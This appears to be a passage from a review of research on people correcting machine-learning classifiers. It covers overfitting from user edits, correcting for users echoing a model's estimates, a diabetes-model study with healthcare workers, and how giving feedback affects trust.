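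Some participants improved their classifiers on the test set, but Wu and colleagues could not identify anything these people had done differently. Even their scores went up and down along the way. The researchers suspect that the successes were largely luck.

They then simulated users in 97,200 runs, varying the data, the type of classifier and the way the user chose words. Some simulated users followed only the score, others followed only the sentiment of the words, and others weighed both as the real participants had. None of these approaches reliably improved the classifiers. The amount of data, which the researchers split 4 to 1 between training and development, made more difference:

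| Labelled texts available | Average effect of edits on test F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | Small gain |
| 1,000 | No clear effect |
| 5,000 | Small loss |

A classifier can learn a lot from a person's corrections when it has few training examples, but with many it has usually already learned which words are useful. This is consistent with the results for EluciDebug, which started with only ten labelled messages, and with the LIMEADE simulations, in which advice helped most when image classifiers had very few labelled images. Wu and colleagues, however, found in simulations that the final score depended far more on the amount of data than on the edits. They suggest that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time.

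The participants in this experiment also had less information than EluciDebug's users, because they saw a score and some examples but not how the classifier weighted each word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might lead to better edits. They also note that their program applied every user decision in full, and suggest treating users' edits as uncertain advice instead.

### When the test set shares the fault

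Wu and colleagues drew their training and test reviews from the same collection. This is standard practice, but it can hide the main benefit of an expert's correction. A spurious input predicts the answer in the data at hand, so removing it will often lower the score on held-out cases from the same source.

Ribeiro and colleagues built two newsgroup classifiers. The one trained without many of the incidental words did worse on other newsgroup posts but better on religious websites, so a developer who had only the newsgroup posts to test on would have rejected it. Deleting the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model could likewise lower its accuracy on past records while making it safer to use.

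A correction that lowers the test score may still be a mistake, since a surprising input, such as "problems" in a positive review, may be valid. Where possible, developers need a second test on cases that break the suspected pattern, such as huskies in snow.

Wu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that routine word-by-word tuning achieves little. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an expert removes a serious fault, because it did not include a planted fault or a change of setting.

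### Users who repeat what the model told them

Overfitting can occur even if users never see a score. Showing users what a model has learned may influence their answers, which the model may then treat as independent confirmation. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) call this double use of data in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

They tested it with a model that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews of kitchen products. The model had 824 words and short phrases to consider but only 500 training reviews. University students and researchers used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words or phrases was relevant to the rating. For 23 people, every slider started at zero. For 22 others, each slider started at the model's own estimate. (The researchers excluded another three of the 48 people they recruited,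 who had rushed or left most of the questions unanswered.)

The starting position seems to have influenced people's answers. For example, the model gave the word "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant. People who saw that estimate gave it 36% on average, while people who did not see it gave 52%. Across all the words, people's answers correlated more strongly with the model's estimates when the estimates were visible (0.46) than when they were hidden (0.33).

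Daee and colleagues' solution is to work out how much the person has added to what the model already knew. It assumes that people combine the model's estimate with their own knowledge according to the rules of probability. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a word is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't:

strength of the user's own evidence = odds the user gives / odds the model showed

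Suppose the model shows an 80% chance that the word is relevant (odds of 4 to 1), and the user answers 90% (odds of 9 to 1). The user's own evidence has a strength of 9/4 = 2.25. Multiplying the model's odds by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, so the model's new estimate should be 90%.

If the program instead treats the user's 90% as independent evidence, it multiplies 4 by 9 and gets odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%. It makes a similar error when a user who knows nothing about the word repeats the model's 80%. It multiplies 4 by 4 and raises the estimate to 94%, although the user added no information. With the correction, that user's evidence has a strength of 1, so the estimate stays at 80%.

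The researchers measured the model's average squared error on 4,649 held-out reviews, where a lower figure is better:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | With corrected feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders started at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | Not applicable |
| Sliders started at the model's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback reduced the error by about 5%, or by about 7% with a correction for repetition. This correction improved the model for all 22 people, and the average gain was larger for those who said they had considered the model's estimates.

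This is the clearest evidence among these studies that ordinary people's knowledge of inputs can improve a model on held-out data. The result differs from that of Wu and colleagues even though both models had only a few hundred training reviews. This may be because the sliders let people express degrees of confidence, and the model weighed their answers against the data instead of deleting words. It may also be because people had no score to try to raise.

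The correction assumes that people combine evidence rationally, which they often don't. Some people may stick too closely to the first number they see, for instance, while others ignore it. Daee and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a program can still benefit from a rough model of its users if that model captures the main way their feedback goes wrong.

### Healthcare workers and a diabetes model

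The people in these experiments judged words, which requires no professional training. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested a system with healthcare workers, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, who had cared for people with diabetes. It cites Schramowski and colleagues on the importance of involving such experts, who know the field but not machine learning.

The model predicted diabetes from eight inputs, such as glucose level and body mass index. Its data came from 768 women of the Pima people, a Native American group, and contained many suspicious values, including unusually many zeros. The 70 participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. They could remove inputs, exclude patients whose values fell outside a chosen range, or have the program fix problems in the data automatically.

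One group saw explanations of the training data, including the spread of each input, the share of extreme values and a data-quality rating. A second group saw explanations of the model, including a ranking of inputs by Shapley value and a list of its main decision rules. A third group saw both.

| Explanations shown | People | Share who improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25 | 59.25% |
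| Model | 27 | 40% |
| Both | 18 | 88.8% |

The paper seems to have swapped either the percentages or the sizes of the first two groups. It reports 59.25% for a group of 25 and 40% for a group of 27, neither of which gives a whole number of people. If swapped, the percentages match 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25. The difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to prefer either kind of explanation on its own.

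The result for people who saw both kinds of explanation is more certain. Their final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either group that saw only one kind. Of these 18 people, 16 improved the model, compared with 26 of the 52 who saw only one kind. That combined figure is the same whichever of the two groups each result belongs to.

However, "improved" here means that participants raised the accuracy shown on their screens, which the researchers had calculated on the test data. Participants could try as many changes as they liked and were told to finish with the highest-scoring settings, so chance alone could produce many successes. If a random change had a one in five chance of raising the score, someone who tried ten changes would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that did. The study therefore can't show whether the edited models would do better on new patients.

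The experiment also had no group without explanations. The researchers left one out because earlier work suggested that people respond positively only when explanations are present. So the experiment can compare kinds of explanation but can't show whether any of them helped people correct the model.

Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why a ranking of inputs may not be enough. Sixteen of them considered explanations of the model insufficient or hard to act on. They already had views about which inputs mattered and tended to rely on those views instead of the ranking. One pointed out that glucose is the most important measure for diabetes, and that specialists and nurses may disagree about insulin. Another wanted to know which risk factors to target in order to protect patients, which a ranking of the model's inputs can't show.

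Explanations of the data gave people something more definite to do than explanations of the model did. A nurse who sees that many patients have an impossible reading can exclude those readings, but has no obvious change to make on learning that the model relies heavily on body mass index. This may be why participants found the data explanations useful for understanding what an edit had done. One person who had seen only explanations of the model said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher".

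Several participants worried about making the model worse. Six of the ten interviewees who had seen only explanations of the model were sceptical about changing the data by hand, and some wanted a group to make the decisions. One proposed that individuals suggest changes and a panel of nurses and doctors approve them. A panel could catch a clinical mistake, but it would still need a hidden test set to check whether an approved change had improved the model.

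The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how well they understood it. In the interviews, 12 people said that being able to change the data improved their trust or understanding. One trusted the system more after removing extreme values. That makes sense if the values were errors, but the person had no independent evidence that the predictions had become more reliable.

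### Watching a model learn

Correcting a model could also improve trust by letting people see whether it learns what they are trying to teach it. Teso and Kersting tested part of this idea with 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. The students watched scripted sessions in which someone else gave the model the right answers.

The model had to classify grids of nine black or white squares. A grid was positive if both top corners were white. Each session had five rounds, and the model's predictions were wrong in the first three and right in the last two. In one session, the students saw only the predictions and correct answers. In another, the display also highlighted the two squares that mattered most to the model, which were the two top corners from the fourth round on. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners. All three sessions used the same grids and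 predictions.

| Share of students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reached the right rule | Explanations did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The explanations changed what students believed about the model's reasoning, as they should if the highlights were faithful. The changes are large, but there were only 17 students, so 35%, 65% and 12% are 6, 11 and 2 people. Each student also saw the same predictions with different explanations, which may have made the study's purpose easy to guess.

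Explanations also changed students' beliefs about accuracy. Only 29% thought the model had learned to classify correctly when the explanations highlighted the wrong squares, even though it made the same predictions as in the session without explanations. Their doubt was reasonable, because a model that uses the wrong squares may fail on other grids. But fewer students then wanted to test it on more images, which could have shown whether it did fail. If the highlights had misrepresented which squares the model used, the students might have dismissed a sound model without checking it.

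### Correcting mistakes one by one

Having to correct a model may affect trust quite differently from watching it learn. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied this with 153 online workers and a simulated system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs.

All participants reviewed three sets of 30 photographs and said whether the system had found the faces correctly. About half also had to fix its mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance, but they told this half that the system would learn from their corrections between sets, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it appeared to update. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, and every participant saw 18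 mistakes in total.

Honeycutt and colleagues expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved and reduce it when the system did not. Instead, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake more memorable, while a correct result requires no further action.

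This result is not direct evidence about correcting explanations, because the system did not explain its answers and the boxes people corrected were the answers themselves. The experiment also does not separate the effect of drawing boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. People who drew boxes believed that it was learning from them, while the others believed that their responses would go to researchers after the task.

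In a July 2026 follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan separated these differences and added two experiments with text. Accuracy was always 80%. In the text experiments, the system decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that contributed most. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the system's answers and rated the highlighted words, and others also replaced those words with their own list.

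| Experiment | People | Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | How accuracy seemed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower trust | Depended on the version |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No significant effect | Got worse |
| Text, fixed order | 144 | No significant effect | Got better |
| Text, varied order | 94 | No significant effect | Got better |

The abstract of the 2026 paper says that correcting objective mistakes lowered trust. That matches the 2020 result, but the new face experiment found no significant effect on trust. People who fixed boxes judged the system's change over time more negatively than people who only marked answers right or wrong, but the difference was barely significant. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. The new experiment reused some of the 2020 data, so it isn't an independent replication.

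In the text experiments, people changed the list of words behind an answer, which is closer to the kind of correction that advocates of explanations have in mind. There was no sign that this raised or lowered trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed from those of the face experiments because the feedback was more subjective. A box with no face in it is plainly a mistake, but people can disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, and changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own way of thinking.

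This suggestion is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it directly. The face and text tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text system gave explanations. A direct test would keep the task and display the same and vary only whether the feedback had one right answer.

In both text experiments, people thought the system became more accurate over the three rounds, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%. This happened in every group, including those who gave no feedback. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. If so, explanations could make people more confident in a system even when its answers don't improve.

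### Having control and using it

Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. This need not conflict with the face experiments, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied willingness to use an algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to reported trust. People may choose a system they can adjust and still trust it less after correcting its mistakes.

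Requiring feedback may also have a different effect from allowing it. In the face experiments, people had to review every photograph and fix every mistake. In most of the studies that Honeycutt and colleagues compare with their own, people could choose whether to give feedback. Someone who occasionally adjusts a recommender to suit their taste has less reason to dwell on its errors than someone who spends ten minutes correcting a model's mistakes.

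EluciDebug's users could choose how to correct the model. They rated their version as more helpful than the labels-only version (4.8 compared with 4.3 out of 6) and did not find it more work. Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct the system, but their experiment did not test this.

Letting users adjust a system can also make it seem better to them when it isn't. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study in which two groups saw the same recommendations of academic papers, and the group that could adjust the recommender rated them as more relevant. A company that asks users whether its correction tools improved the results might therefore be told that they did, even if the tools did nothing.

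People may also believe their corrections improved a model when something else did. In the 2020 face experiment, the system did not use anyone's input, and the rise in accuracy that some participants saw was scripted. Those participants were still more likely to agree that the system had used their input correctly than participants who saw accuracy stay the same.
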